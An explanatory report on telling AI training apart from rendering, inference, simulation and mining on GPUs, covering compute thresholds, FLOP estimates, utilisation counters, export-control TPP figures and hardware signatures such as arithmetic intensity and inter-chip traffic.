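# Telling AI training apart from other GPU use: measuring and tracking computation in data centres, clouds and consumer devices

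## What GPUs are used for and why their use is hard to tell apart

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed the first ones to draw three-dimensional scenes. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its programming guide, early GPUs could carry out only a fixed set of graphics steps. By 2003 programmers could run their own code in parts of that process. In 2006 Nvidia, now the leading maker of GPUs, introduced CUDA, a system for running non-graphics calculations on a GPU. People now use GPUs to train language models, answer chatbot queries, render films, simulate airflow and play games. The chip does much the same arithmetic in most of these jobs, and nothing on the outside of the machine shows which one is running.

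A computer's main processor, the central processing unit (CPU), runs a sequence of instructions as fast as possible and can handle a few tens of sequences at once. A GPU handles thousands, each more slowly. Nvidia's 5090, a graphics card for home computers, has 170 compute units with 128 processing elements each, or 21,760 in all, according to course notes from Oregon State University (2025). Most of that hardware sits idle unless a problem splits into thousands of pieces that can all be processed the same way. Operating systems, word processors and most business software do not split up that way, so ordinary program code mostly runs on CPUs, and even a server full of GPUs needs CPUs to run everything else.

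Graphics work divides easily into calculations that can run at the same time. A 4K film frame has more than eight million pixels, and a program can usually work out the colour of one without waiting for the others. To turn or resize an object, the program multiplies the coordinates of every corner point by the same small table of numbers, called a matrix. Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, also use matrices, but far larger ones. Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own stored numbers and adds up the products, and no sum within a layer depends on another. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes AI jobs as large numbers of matrix multiplications, which the chip carries out by repeatedly multiplying and adding. Chip makers have added circuits for this operation, and they sell some data-centre chips,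 usually called AI chips, mainly for AI.

### The main uses

An animation studio might rent a server with eight GPUs in a data centre in spring, and an AI company might take over the lease in summer. Nobody would need to move the machine or change a part. Each computing job that either tenant runs on it, such as rendering a night's batch of film frames or running a chatbot service, is called a workload.

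The studio uses its GPUs for rendering, which means computing images or video frames from a description of a scene. Games also use rendering, but the GPU often has to finish each frame in about a sixtieth of a second. Video editors and streaming services also use GPUs to compress and convert footage.

An AI company uses GPUs mainly for training and inference. A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, and training means adjusting them repeatedly using data until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a reply to a chatbot user, without changing the parameters. Training usually begins with one very long run, called pre-training. Later stages include fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score for each answer guides further adjustment. Producing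 those answers is the same calculation as inference, so a training job can include a great deal of inference.

An AI company's work also doesn't divide neatly into training and inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing, reports in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies spend heavily on experiments at various scales before the run that produces a named model. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI's computation in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference. In 2024, research and development took the larger share.

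Scientists use GPUs to simulate things such as fluids and energy transport. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), 276 of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers contained GPUs or similar accelerators in June 2026, up from 255 six months earlier, and 107 of the 276 used Nvidia's Hopper chips. The Hopper family includes the H100, which AI companies have bought in very large numbers, so knowing that someone bought Hopper chips is not enough to tell what they want them for.

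Cryptocurrency miners use GPUs to search for numbers that solve a puzzle, and earn coins when they find one. GPU mining shrank after Ethereum, the largest currency mined on GPUs, stopped using mining in 2022. Phones and laptops contain small GPUs and often a separate circuit for neural networks. They use these for small inference tasks, such as blurring the background of a video call or turning speech into text.

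### Why regulators look for large training runs

Regulators have no interest in most of this activity. Governments and researchers want to pick out the largest training runs because those runs have tended to produce the most capable general-purpose models, which have more potential for harm, such as automated hacking. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the case for using the amount of computation as the test in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computation used to train a model and how accurately it predicts data, and models that predict better tend to be more capable. Computation is also easy to calculate. Developers can estimate it before a run starts, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Because more computation costs more money, a rule based on it falls mainly on companies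 with a lot to spend.

Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but it is no longer in force (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*).

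These thresholds measure the total work done, which is easy to confuse with the speed of the chip. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week at that speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. If the rented server held eight A100s, it would need about 127 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. About 4,100 A100s could do it in 90 days, but a real run would need more because chips do not sustain their top speed for months. The gamer and the animation studio fall below this threshold. So does the AI company in the example, unless its server is one of hundreds or thousands working on the same model.

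Computation is only a rough guide to risk, and Heim and Koessler recommend it as a first filter, with tests of the model itself to follow. The guide has probably become rougher since they wrote. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives two reasons: reinforcement learning has grown in importance relative to pre-training, and so has the computation that a model uses while it is running. Ansari presses the second point. Existing thresholds do not cover inference at all, yet a model that reasons at length or tries many answers might match one that took a hundred times more computation to train. (The hundredfold figure is an illustration and not a measurement.)

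People also disagree about what belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning typically added only about 1%. That argument looks weaker now that reinforcement learning accounts for a larger share. The explanatory text of the EU Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which are training examples generated by a model. On the chip, generating those examples is inference. The legal total therefore includes both training and some inference, so even perfectly separating the two would not be enough to measure it.

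Regulators currently rely on developers to report that total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that none had an independent technical way to check the figures developers gave them.

### Five questions about the same chips

Checking a developer's figure takes more than finding its chips. It helps to separate five questions: how many chips exist, where they are, who is using them, what kind of job they run, and how much computation the job uses. The rented server shows that the answer to one question can change without the others changing.

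| Question | Animation studio as tenant | AI company as tenant |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips? | Eight | Eight |
| Where are they? | In the data centre | In the same room |
| Who is using them? | The studio | The AI company |
| What kind of job? | Rendering | Training, inference or both |
| How much computation? | A lot before a film's deadline, little afterwards | A lot during a run, little between runs |

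A perfect register of chips and their addresses would not show an inspector that the lease had passed to a new tenant. If the register also named the tenant, the inspector would know that an AI company had moved in, but not whether it was training a model or serving customers.

Something similar happened on a far larger scale in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. It belonged to SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* gives the size as more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts. Even if each chip were no faster than an A100, that many could pass 10^25 FLOP in under two days at full speed. The data centre changed users but not owners, and it is harder to say whether the kind of job changed. xAI and Anthropic both develop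 AI models, so a test that could only separate AI from graphics might have detected no difference. Anthropic said the deal would let it raise the usage limits on its products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). That suggests inference, though Anthropic could later use the same chips for training.

Less is publicly known about the lower rows of the table. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. This unit measures capacity, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports from Epoch AI's data that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to an owner, but had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the world total. (Koopmanschap and Barten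 call these chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, because the total is so close to Epoch AI's.) The search for buildings covered only large, visible sites, and a more thorough one would find more. Still, learning which company owns a chip is evidently much easier than learning where the chip is.

The owner of a GPU is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Google owns an enormous fleet of chips, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares it with Google's other products and with outside customers. Outsiders do not know the proportions, which is why Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Even the rough figure for how OpenAI divides its computing power between research and inference comes from reported numbers rather than outside measurements of the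 chips.

Applying a compute threshold requires the last three answers together. A rendering job and a training run can use the same number of FLOP, so the amount of computation is not enough to identify training. A job recognised as training may still be too small to matter. A run may also spread over many servers, so someone has to know which servers the same customer is using. Heim and colleagues treat these as separate tasks for a cloud company: identity verification, workload classification (deciding what kind of job is running) and compute accounting (estimating how much computation it has used). In 2024 they judged all three likely to be feasible for very large AI jobs.

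Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) were more cautious. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, they listed as an open question whether anyone can reliably sort workloads into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Heim and colleagues were thinking of jobs so large that few customers could run them, and they too listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. A method that recognises training runs by customers with nothing to hide may fail when a customer has a reason to disguise one.

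## Counting the computation a GPU has done

An outsider can calculate the most computation a customer could have done from the number of GPUs the customer had, their speed and how long the customer kept them. Estimating how much one training run used is harder. This requires readings from the chips or facts about the model, and estimates from these two sources can easily differ by a factor of two.

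### Allocated and measured budgets

Heim and colleagues call the computation available to a customer a compute budget, and they estimate it in two ways. One starts from the hardware allocated to the customer, which a cloud company already records for billing:

allocated budget = number of chips × peak speed × time × assumed utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak FLOP per second that it delivers. Assuming 100% utilisation gives the most computation the hardware could have done.

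Suppose the AI company in the earlier example leases its server of eight A100s for 90 days. At 312 trillion FLOP per second each, the chips could complete about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. This is an upper limit on the computation used for any single job, and the actual amount may be far lower. The company could use the full amount on one training run, split it between six, or run a chatbot by day and leave the chips idle at night, and the lease would look the same in each case. Assuming a more realistic utilisation, such as 40%, gives a better estimate of the company's total, but that estimate is not a strict limit because a skilled engineering team might do better than 40%.

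The limit is still useful for ruling customers out. Very few customers of any cloud company have enough hardware to train a frontier model, so a calculation based on billing data shows which ones are worth examining more closely.

The other estimate, the measured budget, uses readings from the hardware. The most direct readings come from performance counters, circuits on the chip that count events such as instructions carried out. Multiplying the time the arithmetic circuits were active by their peak speed gives an estimate of the FLOP completed. Memory traffic is less direct, but an observer who knows roughly how much arithmetic a job does for each byte it reads can estimate the arithmetic from the number of bytes. Electrical power is the least direct of the three. A working chip draws much more power than an idle one, but power does not rise in proportion to computation, so an observer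 has to calibrate the relationship for each model of chip. Traffic between servers shows which of them are working on the same job, so an observer can tell which totals to add together.

A measured budget is also an upper limit for any one job, because some of the operations counted may have belonged to other jobs. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the computing speed available to the customer as well as the total. If a customer splits a model's training between two cloud companies, each company's total may stay under a threshold, but the speed would still show that the customer had enough hardware to cross it.

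### The developer's formula

A developer can ignore the hardware and count from the model instead. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, gives this approximation for large, dense language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token.

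The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. This takes about 4 FLOP, because it needs one set of matrix multiplications to trace the error back through the layers and another to find the change for each parameter. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

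One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a small model by current standards, but training it takes almost four times as much computation as the eight A100s could do in 90 days at full speed. The lease alone shows that the tenant did not train it on that server in that time.

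For another unnamed language model, the Commission estimates computation from GPU time. The model has 1 billion parameters, and its developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed 50% of peak, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives the same total only if the developer trained the model on about 110 trillion tokens, but the largest token count in the Commission's other examples is 36 trillion. The chips may have run far below 50% of peak, or the hours may have included other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate. The annex does not give the model's token count, so its figures are not enough to explain the difference.

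Smaller disagreements are normal even when everyone reports honestly. Chip-hours include time the chips spend waiting for data, for each other or for engineers to restart a failed run. Chips also do arithmetic that the formula leaves out. To save memory, a training program often discards intermediate results and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips do 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a third more than the formula gives. The Commission lets developers leave this repeated work out of their totals, but a counter on the chip would include it.

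The formula leaves out the arithmetic that a language model uses to compare each token with the others in a passage, which matters more as passages get longer. It also gives too high a figure for mixture-of-experts models if all the parameters are counted, because each token passes through only some of them. Reinforcement learning adds about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates, and the chips do this work whether or not the law counts it.

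In a study of training compute thresholds for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest checking developers' declarations by comparing the hardware estimate with the model estimate. That would catch a large and careless understatement. But the two estimates were far apart for the 1-billion-parameter model with no sign of dishonesty, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions, not proof of a false report. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

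### How many chips 10^26 FLOP takes

To reach the 2023 US order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 34% of peak speed, a customer would need about 60,000 H100s, according to Heim and colleagues. With the Commission's figure for the H100's peak, the sum goes like this:

1. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds.
2. At 34% of 989 trillion FLOP per second, each chip delivers about 336 trillion.
3. Over the 90 days, each chip completes about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP.
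4. Dividing 10^26 by that number gives about 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues do not say what peak speed they used, so it is unclear why their answer is so much higher. They would have reached 60,000 with a peak of about 630 trillion FLOP per second, or with a run of 57 days instead of 90.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 50% of peak, the Commission's assumption, 26,000 H100s would be enough.

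### What utilisation readings measure

It would be better to measure utilisation than to assume it, but the best-known reading, "GPU utilisation" in Nvidia's monitoring software, is only the percentage of time during which the chip had any work running. On the 5090 graphics card, the reading would be 100% for a program that kept one of the 170 compute units busy all day and left the others idle.

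The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, part of the documentation for the GPU monitoring tool KempnerPulse, describes several more specific counters. Some of the most useful concern tensor cores, Nvidia's circuits for multiplying matrices. The table compares these readings with model FLOP utilisation, which developers calculate from the formula above.

| Measure | What it gives | Why it can mislead |
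|---|---|---|
| Engine active (close to "GPU utilisation") | Share of time the chip had any work | A tiny job can show 100% |
| Compute units active | Share of cycles in which the compute units had work assigned | The units may be waiting for data |
| Memory active | Share of cycles in which memory was moving data | About 80% is the practical maximum, and moving data is not arithmetic |
| Tensor cores active | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were running | It includes repeated work and does not give the length of the numbers |
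| Model FLOP utilisation | FLOP from the formula, as a share of peak | It requires the number of parameters and tokens |

KempnerPulse has a category for chips that are busy but do little, meaning that the engine is active at least 40% of the time but the compute units are active less than 25% of the time. Likely causes include waiting and programs too small to fill the chip. The Kempner Institute quotes Nvidia's guidance that a reading of 80% or more for the compute units is necessary but not sufficient for effective use.

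The tool also combines four counters into a single score called "Real Utilization". By default, the compute units and the tensor cores each make up 35% of the score, memory 20% and the engine 10%. A chip whose engine is always active, with its compute units at 90%, memory at 80% and tensor cores at 10%, scores 61%. That score might help an engineer find idle chips, but multiplying it by the chip's peak speed would greatly overstate the matrix arithmetic the chip had done. The tensor-core reading of 10% is a much better guide to that arithmetic.

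Model FLOP utilisation compares the arithmetic that the model needed with the most that the chips could have done:

model FLOP utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (chips × peak speed × time)

If the 3.8-billion-parameter model had taken 62,000 hours of H100 time, the result would be 34%. The tensor cores would probably have been active for longer than that figure suggests. If the program repeated every forward pass to save memory, they would have done about 45% of their peak arithmetic, including 11 points of repeated work. The 34% matters to a developer trying to train models cheaply, but a verifier without access to the model cannot calculate it, because the parameter and token counts have to come from the developer. The tensor-core reading doesn't require those counts, so it is the more practical starting point for measuring computation from outside.

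The 34% and 50% used in the earlier sums are assumptions rather than counter readings. Using 50% instead of 34% raises the estimated FLOP by almost half, which is more than the Commission's 30% margin.

### Number formats and total processing performance

Storing numbers in fewer bits can change the count even more. A computer uses a fixed number of bits for each number, such as 32, 16, 8 or 4. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take up less memory and the chip can process more of them per second. An H100 can do 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers.

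The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula does not include number length, so switching from 16 bits to 8 does not change a model's official total. But if the chips run at the same share of their peak speed, the switch halves the chip-hours. An outsider who sees only the chip-hours and assumes 16-bit arithmetic would then record half the true amount. For the same reason, an allocated budget is a safe upper limit only if it is calculated from the chip's speed in the fastest format the job could have used. Many training runs also mix formats, so no single peak speed is right for the whole run.

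US export controls use a measure that adjusts for number length, called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US agency in charge of export controls, defines it as:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits

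TPP includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion at 8 bits. A chip's TPP is its highest score across number formats. Operations on whole numbers count too, although they are not FLOP. TPP excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in a matrix.

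The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists a TPP of 15,832 for the H100 and 36,000 for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. Dividing by 16 gives the H100's 16-bit speed, about 989 trillion FLOP per second, and an upper limit of 2,250 trillion for the B200's. If the newer chip's peak 16-bit speed is that high, about 17,000 B200s running at 34% of peak could complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

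| Chip and number format | Share of peak speed | Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 34% | 38,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 50% | 26,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 34% | 19,000 |
| B200, 16-bit | 34% | 17,000 |
| B200, 8-bit | 34% | 8,400 |

(The B200 rows assume that it reaches its full TPP in both formats.)

This shortcut does not work for every chip. The B300 has a TPP of 54,000, 50% higher than the B200's, but the difference probably comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic. A developer training in 16-bit numbers might gain little from using the B300.

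TPP measures speed, so comparing it with a compute threshold requires a length of time. In November 2026, the Bureau issued a rule on remote access to AI chips that applies above 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips in a group. At 15,832 TPP each, about 758 H100s would reach the threshold.

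Together, those chips can do about 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second at 16 bits, or 2.4 × 10^25 in a year at peak speed. At 34% of peak, they would complete about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the European threshold of 10^25. At 34% of their 8-bit peak, they would complete 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, crossing the threshold in less than eight months.

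## How training, inference, rendering and other jobs differ inside the hardware

Even jobs that perform the same number of floating-point operations (FLOP) differ in how much data they keep in memory, how often they read it, which circuits they use and what they send to other chips.

### One step of training

Pre-training repeats one step many thousands of times, with a new batch of text each time. An example batch in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook by Google DeepMind researchers, has 4 million tokens. On a single GPU, as Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* explains, the step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. In a large run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different parts of the batch, so they also have to combine their results:

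1. In the forward pass, the chips run the text through the model's layers and measure how far its predictions are from the real next tokens. They save the intermediate results of each layer, called activations, because the backward pass needs them.
2. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer to the first and calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. These numbers are the gradients, one for each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.
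3. The groups of chips then exchange gradients and combine them, so that every copy of the model will change in the same way.
4. Finally, a procedure called the optimizer uses the combined gradients to adjust the parameters. This takes little arithmetic, but the optimizer keeps its own records for each parameter from one step to the next.

All of this takes up far more memory than the model itself. Training a large model takes 18 bytes per parameter, according to Narayanan's 2025 lecture slides: 2 for the parameter, 4 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for the optimizer's records. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,260 GB, enough to fill almost sixteen 80 GB H100s, not counting saved activations.

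Activations can take up even more memory. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the example of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. During training, its parameters and optimizer records might take 140 GB, and its activations about 2,500 GB, even after the training program has discarded most of them to recalculate later.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

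A language model answers a question in two phases. In the first, usually called prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together because they are available from the start. For each token, it stores some numbers in an area of memory called the key-value cache and uses them to process later tokens.

The model then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decoding. Each token depends on the ones before it, so every new token requires another forward pass. For each pass, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, along with the cache for that conversation.

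Neither phase involves a backward pass, so there are no gradients or optimizer records to store, and the chip can throw away each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. How To Scale Your Model gives 26 GB for the parameters of Llama 2 13B during inference. An 8,000-token prompt adds only about 80 MB of activations at a time. The cache is the part that grows. A single conversation of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 GB, so the caches of four such conversations take more memory than the model. (Many newer models use designs with smaller caches.)

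A training run fills memory in much the same way at every step. In a chatbot service, memory use rises as conversations get longer and falls as they end. The service also has to answer quickly, while a training run only has to process as many tokens per hour as possible. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) describes how current software adds new prompts to a batch while other users' answers are still in progress, so a chip often processes prompts and generates answers at the same time instead of alternating neatly between the two.

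### Arithmetic intensity

The clearest difference between training and text generation is how much arithmetic the chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity:

arithmetic intensity = FLOP performed ÷ bytes moved

A chip has a similar ratio, which is its arithmetic speed divided by the rate at which it can read memory. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, an H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. Its 16-bit speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second, so its ratio is about 295 FLOP per byte. A job that does less arithmetic per byte leaves the arithmetic circuits waiting for data part of the time, while a job that does more is limited by the speed of those circuits.

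Suppose a single H100 runs the 13-billion-parameter model for one user:

1. The parameters take up 26 GB, at 2 bytes each.
2. To generate a token the chip has to read all of them, which takes about 7.8 milliseconds.
3. The arithmetic comes to 2 FLOP per parameter, or 26 billion FLOP. At peak speed that takes about 0.026 milliseconds.

The job does 26 billion FLOP for 26 billion bytes, an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte. The arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, although the "GPU utilisation" reading described in the last section would be close to 100%.

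A company that ran its chips like this would waste a lot of money, so it serves many users together in a batch. If the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for 100 users' next tokens, the intensity for that part of the work rises to about 100. Keeping the arithmetic circuits fully busy would take about 295 users, but their caches may not fit in memory. An 80 GB chip holding the 13-billion-parameter model has room for about eight caches of 6.7 GB. Batching also does not raise the intensity of the work that reads the caches, because each user has a separate one. In this model, it stays at about 1 FLOP per byte for any number of users.

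During prefill, a chip processing a 1,000-token prompt can use each parameter 1,000 times for each read from memory, which raises the arithmetic intensity to several hundred. Training also processes thousands of tokens together. Low intensity is therefore good evidence that a chip is generating text rather than pre-training a model, but high intensity could come from training or from many users sending long prompts.

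The figure of 295 applies only to 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Scientific programs often use 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes much more slowly. Nvidia (2022) gave preliminary speeds of 30 trillion operations per second for these, or 60 trillion on the tensor cores, so the balance point is only about 9 to 18 FLOP per byte. Slides from ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course run by Argonne National Laboratory, give 5 to 10 as typical for computers in general. Even that range is hard for many simulations to reach, because it requires 40 to 80 operations on every 8-byte number the chip loads. A fluid simulation might read the values at a few neighbouring points and do only a little arithmetic on them, so its ratio of operations to bytes can be similar to that of text generation.

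### Circuits for graphics, video and science

Some jobs use parts of a GPU that language models do not need. A GPU draws a frame by running small programs called shaders, which work out where the corners of an object appear on the screen and what colour each pixel should be. Many graphics chips also have ray-tracing cores, which calculate where a ray of light hits an object. Separate circuits compress (encode) and decompress (decode) video. These circuits are fixed-function, meaning they cannot be programmed to do anything else.

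Chip makers have removed most of these parts from their leading AI chips. Nvidia says the H100 is not meant primarily for graphics, and only 4 of its 132 compute units can run the usual graphics shaders. A product list from the distributor PNY (2025) shows no ray-tracing cores for the H100 or its successor, the H200, but 142 for the L40S, a data-centre chip sold for graphics as well as AI. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, also leaves the dedicated graphics hardware of its gaming chips out of its data-centre AI chips, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's CDNA 3 Compute Architecture* (2023).

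Nvidia's *Video Decode GPU Requirements* lists video decoders but no encoders for the A100, H100, H200 and B200. Decoders are useful for AI because many models accept video as input.

| Part | Main use | H100 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | Matrix multiplication | 528 | 568 |
| Ray-tracing cores | Rendering | None | 142 |
| Video encoders | Compressing video | None | 3 |
| Video decoders | Unpacking video | 7 | 3 |
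| Memory speed, in trillion bytes per second | All jobs | 3.35 | 0.86 |

(Tensor cores differ in speed between models, so the L40S's larger number does not make it faster at AI.)

The chip model is therefore evidence of the buyer's intended use. A company that buys thousands of H100s is unlikely to want them for games or film rendering. H100s can render, because their ordinary compute units can trace rays in software, but the buyer would be paying for tensor cores and fast memory that most rendering barely uses. The animation studio in the earlier example would probably have got better value from L40S chips than from its A100 server.

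An L40S can render, encode video, run a chatbot or fine-tune a small model, so buying one reveals very little about its intended use. Buying an H100 suggests the work isn't graphics, but it could be training, inference or simulation. The H100 retains circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which simulations need because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Its tensor cores can also process 64-bit numbers, so a busy tensor core doesn't prove that the chip is running AI. Knowing the length of the numbers would help distinguish AI from simulation, since training large language models mainly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

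Chips for AI and chips for science may become slightly easier to tell apart. AMD describes its MI455X as a chip for frontier AI, and plans a related model for 2027, the MI430X, for scientific computing and government-backed AI projects. A laboratory could use the MI430X for either, so its purchase would not show which kind of work the laboratory was running.

Cryptocurrency mining doesn't use a GPU's special graphics circuits, and usually doesn't use its tensor cores. A miner runs a scrambling function called a hash on one guess after another until the output meets a target. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that this kind of puzzle runs on a GPU's general-purpose units unless someone designs it for the tensor cores. In language models, by contrast, matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the FLOP. *Hardware-Level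 Governance of AI Compute* cites a related sign of AI work, a high share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. This may help to separate AI from mining or rendering, but it does little to separate training from inference, because the share is high in both.

### What the chips send to each other

Training and inference differ greatly in what they send over the network. During training, a 70-billion-parameter model has 70 billion gradients, and every copy of the model has to share its gradients at every step. At 2 bytes each, they come to 140 GB. In the setup Narayanan describes, the gradients take 4 bytes each, for 280 GB, and the chips then send the updated parameters to every copy, which adds another 140 GB.

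It is possible to estimate how often this happens. With a batch of 4 million tokens, one training step for this model takes:

6 × 70 billion × 4 million ≈ 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP

At 34% of peak speed, 1,024 H100s would need about five seconds for that. Each copy of the model would therefore send at least 140 GB every five seconds, for weeks. (Developers can exchange gradients less often, which matters for training over slow links.)

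A 500-word chatbot answer is about 3 KB of text, so the service would have to send more than 40 million of them to match the gradients that one copy of the model shares in one step. Almost none of the gradient traffic leaves the data centre, so someone watching only the building's internet connection would miss it. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to have regular traffic between servers, little traffic to the outside world, a fairly constant load on the chips, and tens of thousands of chips working on one job.

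Traffic between chips inside a server is much less useful as a sign of training. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB even without any training data, so it does not fit on one H100. If eight chips in a server share the model, each calculates part of every layer, and they have to combine their partial results before they can go on. Suppose the model has 80 layers, passes 8,192 numbers from one layer to the next and combines results twice per layer:

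1. Each exchange involves 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes, or about 16 KB per chip.
2. Each token needs 160 exchanges, so each chip contributes about 2.6 MB.
3. A 500-word answer is roughly 650 tokens, which comes to about 1.7 GB per chip.

The server moves gigabytes internally, in small and extremely frequent exchanges between chips, to produce 3 KB of text. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a fixed delay of about 30 microseconds for a common type of exchange between H100s in one server, even when the message is a single byte. At 160 exchanges per token, this delay adds nearly 5 milliseconds to every token, which is why makers build very fast links between the chips in a server. Those in an H100 server can carry up to 900 GB per second for each chip.

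Inference can also produce heavy traffic between servers. If the parts of a mixture-of-experts model are on different servers, the data for each token has to travel to the server with the right part and back, in both training and inference. Large simulations also cause regular traffic between servers, because each chip usually handles one region of space and needs the latest values from neighbouring regions. Rendering and mining cause very little. A chip can finish a film frame without data from any other chip, and a miner sends only a short message when it finds a solution.

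An exchange of data as large as the whole model, repeated every few seconds, is still a strong sign of training, and much more informative than heavy network traffic alone.

### Jobs that fit more than one category

The descriptions so far fit pre-training and an ordinary chatbot fairly well. A lot of current AI work falls between the two, most importantly reinforcement learning.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning models as a repeating loop. The model writes several answers to each task in a batch, and a checking program or another model scores them. The chips then update the model's parameters and copy the new values to the machines that write the next round of answers.

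Generating the answers often takes most of a step. Gholipour and colleagues measured an average of 49%, or 58% when the model generated longer reasoning. Earlier studies they cite found about 70%, 85% and over 90%. *TAILROLL* (2026), which presents a way to speed up generation, reports one test in which generation took 1,946 of a step's 3,135 seconds (62%) without the speed-up and 1,287 of 2,447 seconds (53%) with it. The share depends so much on answer length and software quality that no single figure could identify a job as reinforcement learning.

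Text generation can take most of the chips' time while accounting for a minority of the FLOP, because its arithmetic intensity is low. If the chips train once on each token they generate, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP (2 out of 8 per parameter). A verifier who sampled the chips' activity at random moments could therefore see mostly inference, even though counting FLOP would show that most of the computation was in the updates.

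The load on the chips varies during reinforcement learning, unlike the steady load that Heim and colleagues expected in 2024 from large training runs. In the simplest setup, the parameter update cannot start until every answer is complete, so chips with short answers sit idle while others finish long ones. A common method compares each answer with the others for the same task. If they all get the same score, the inference that produced them has no effect on the parameters, even though it was part of a training run.

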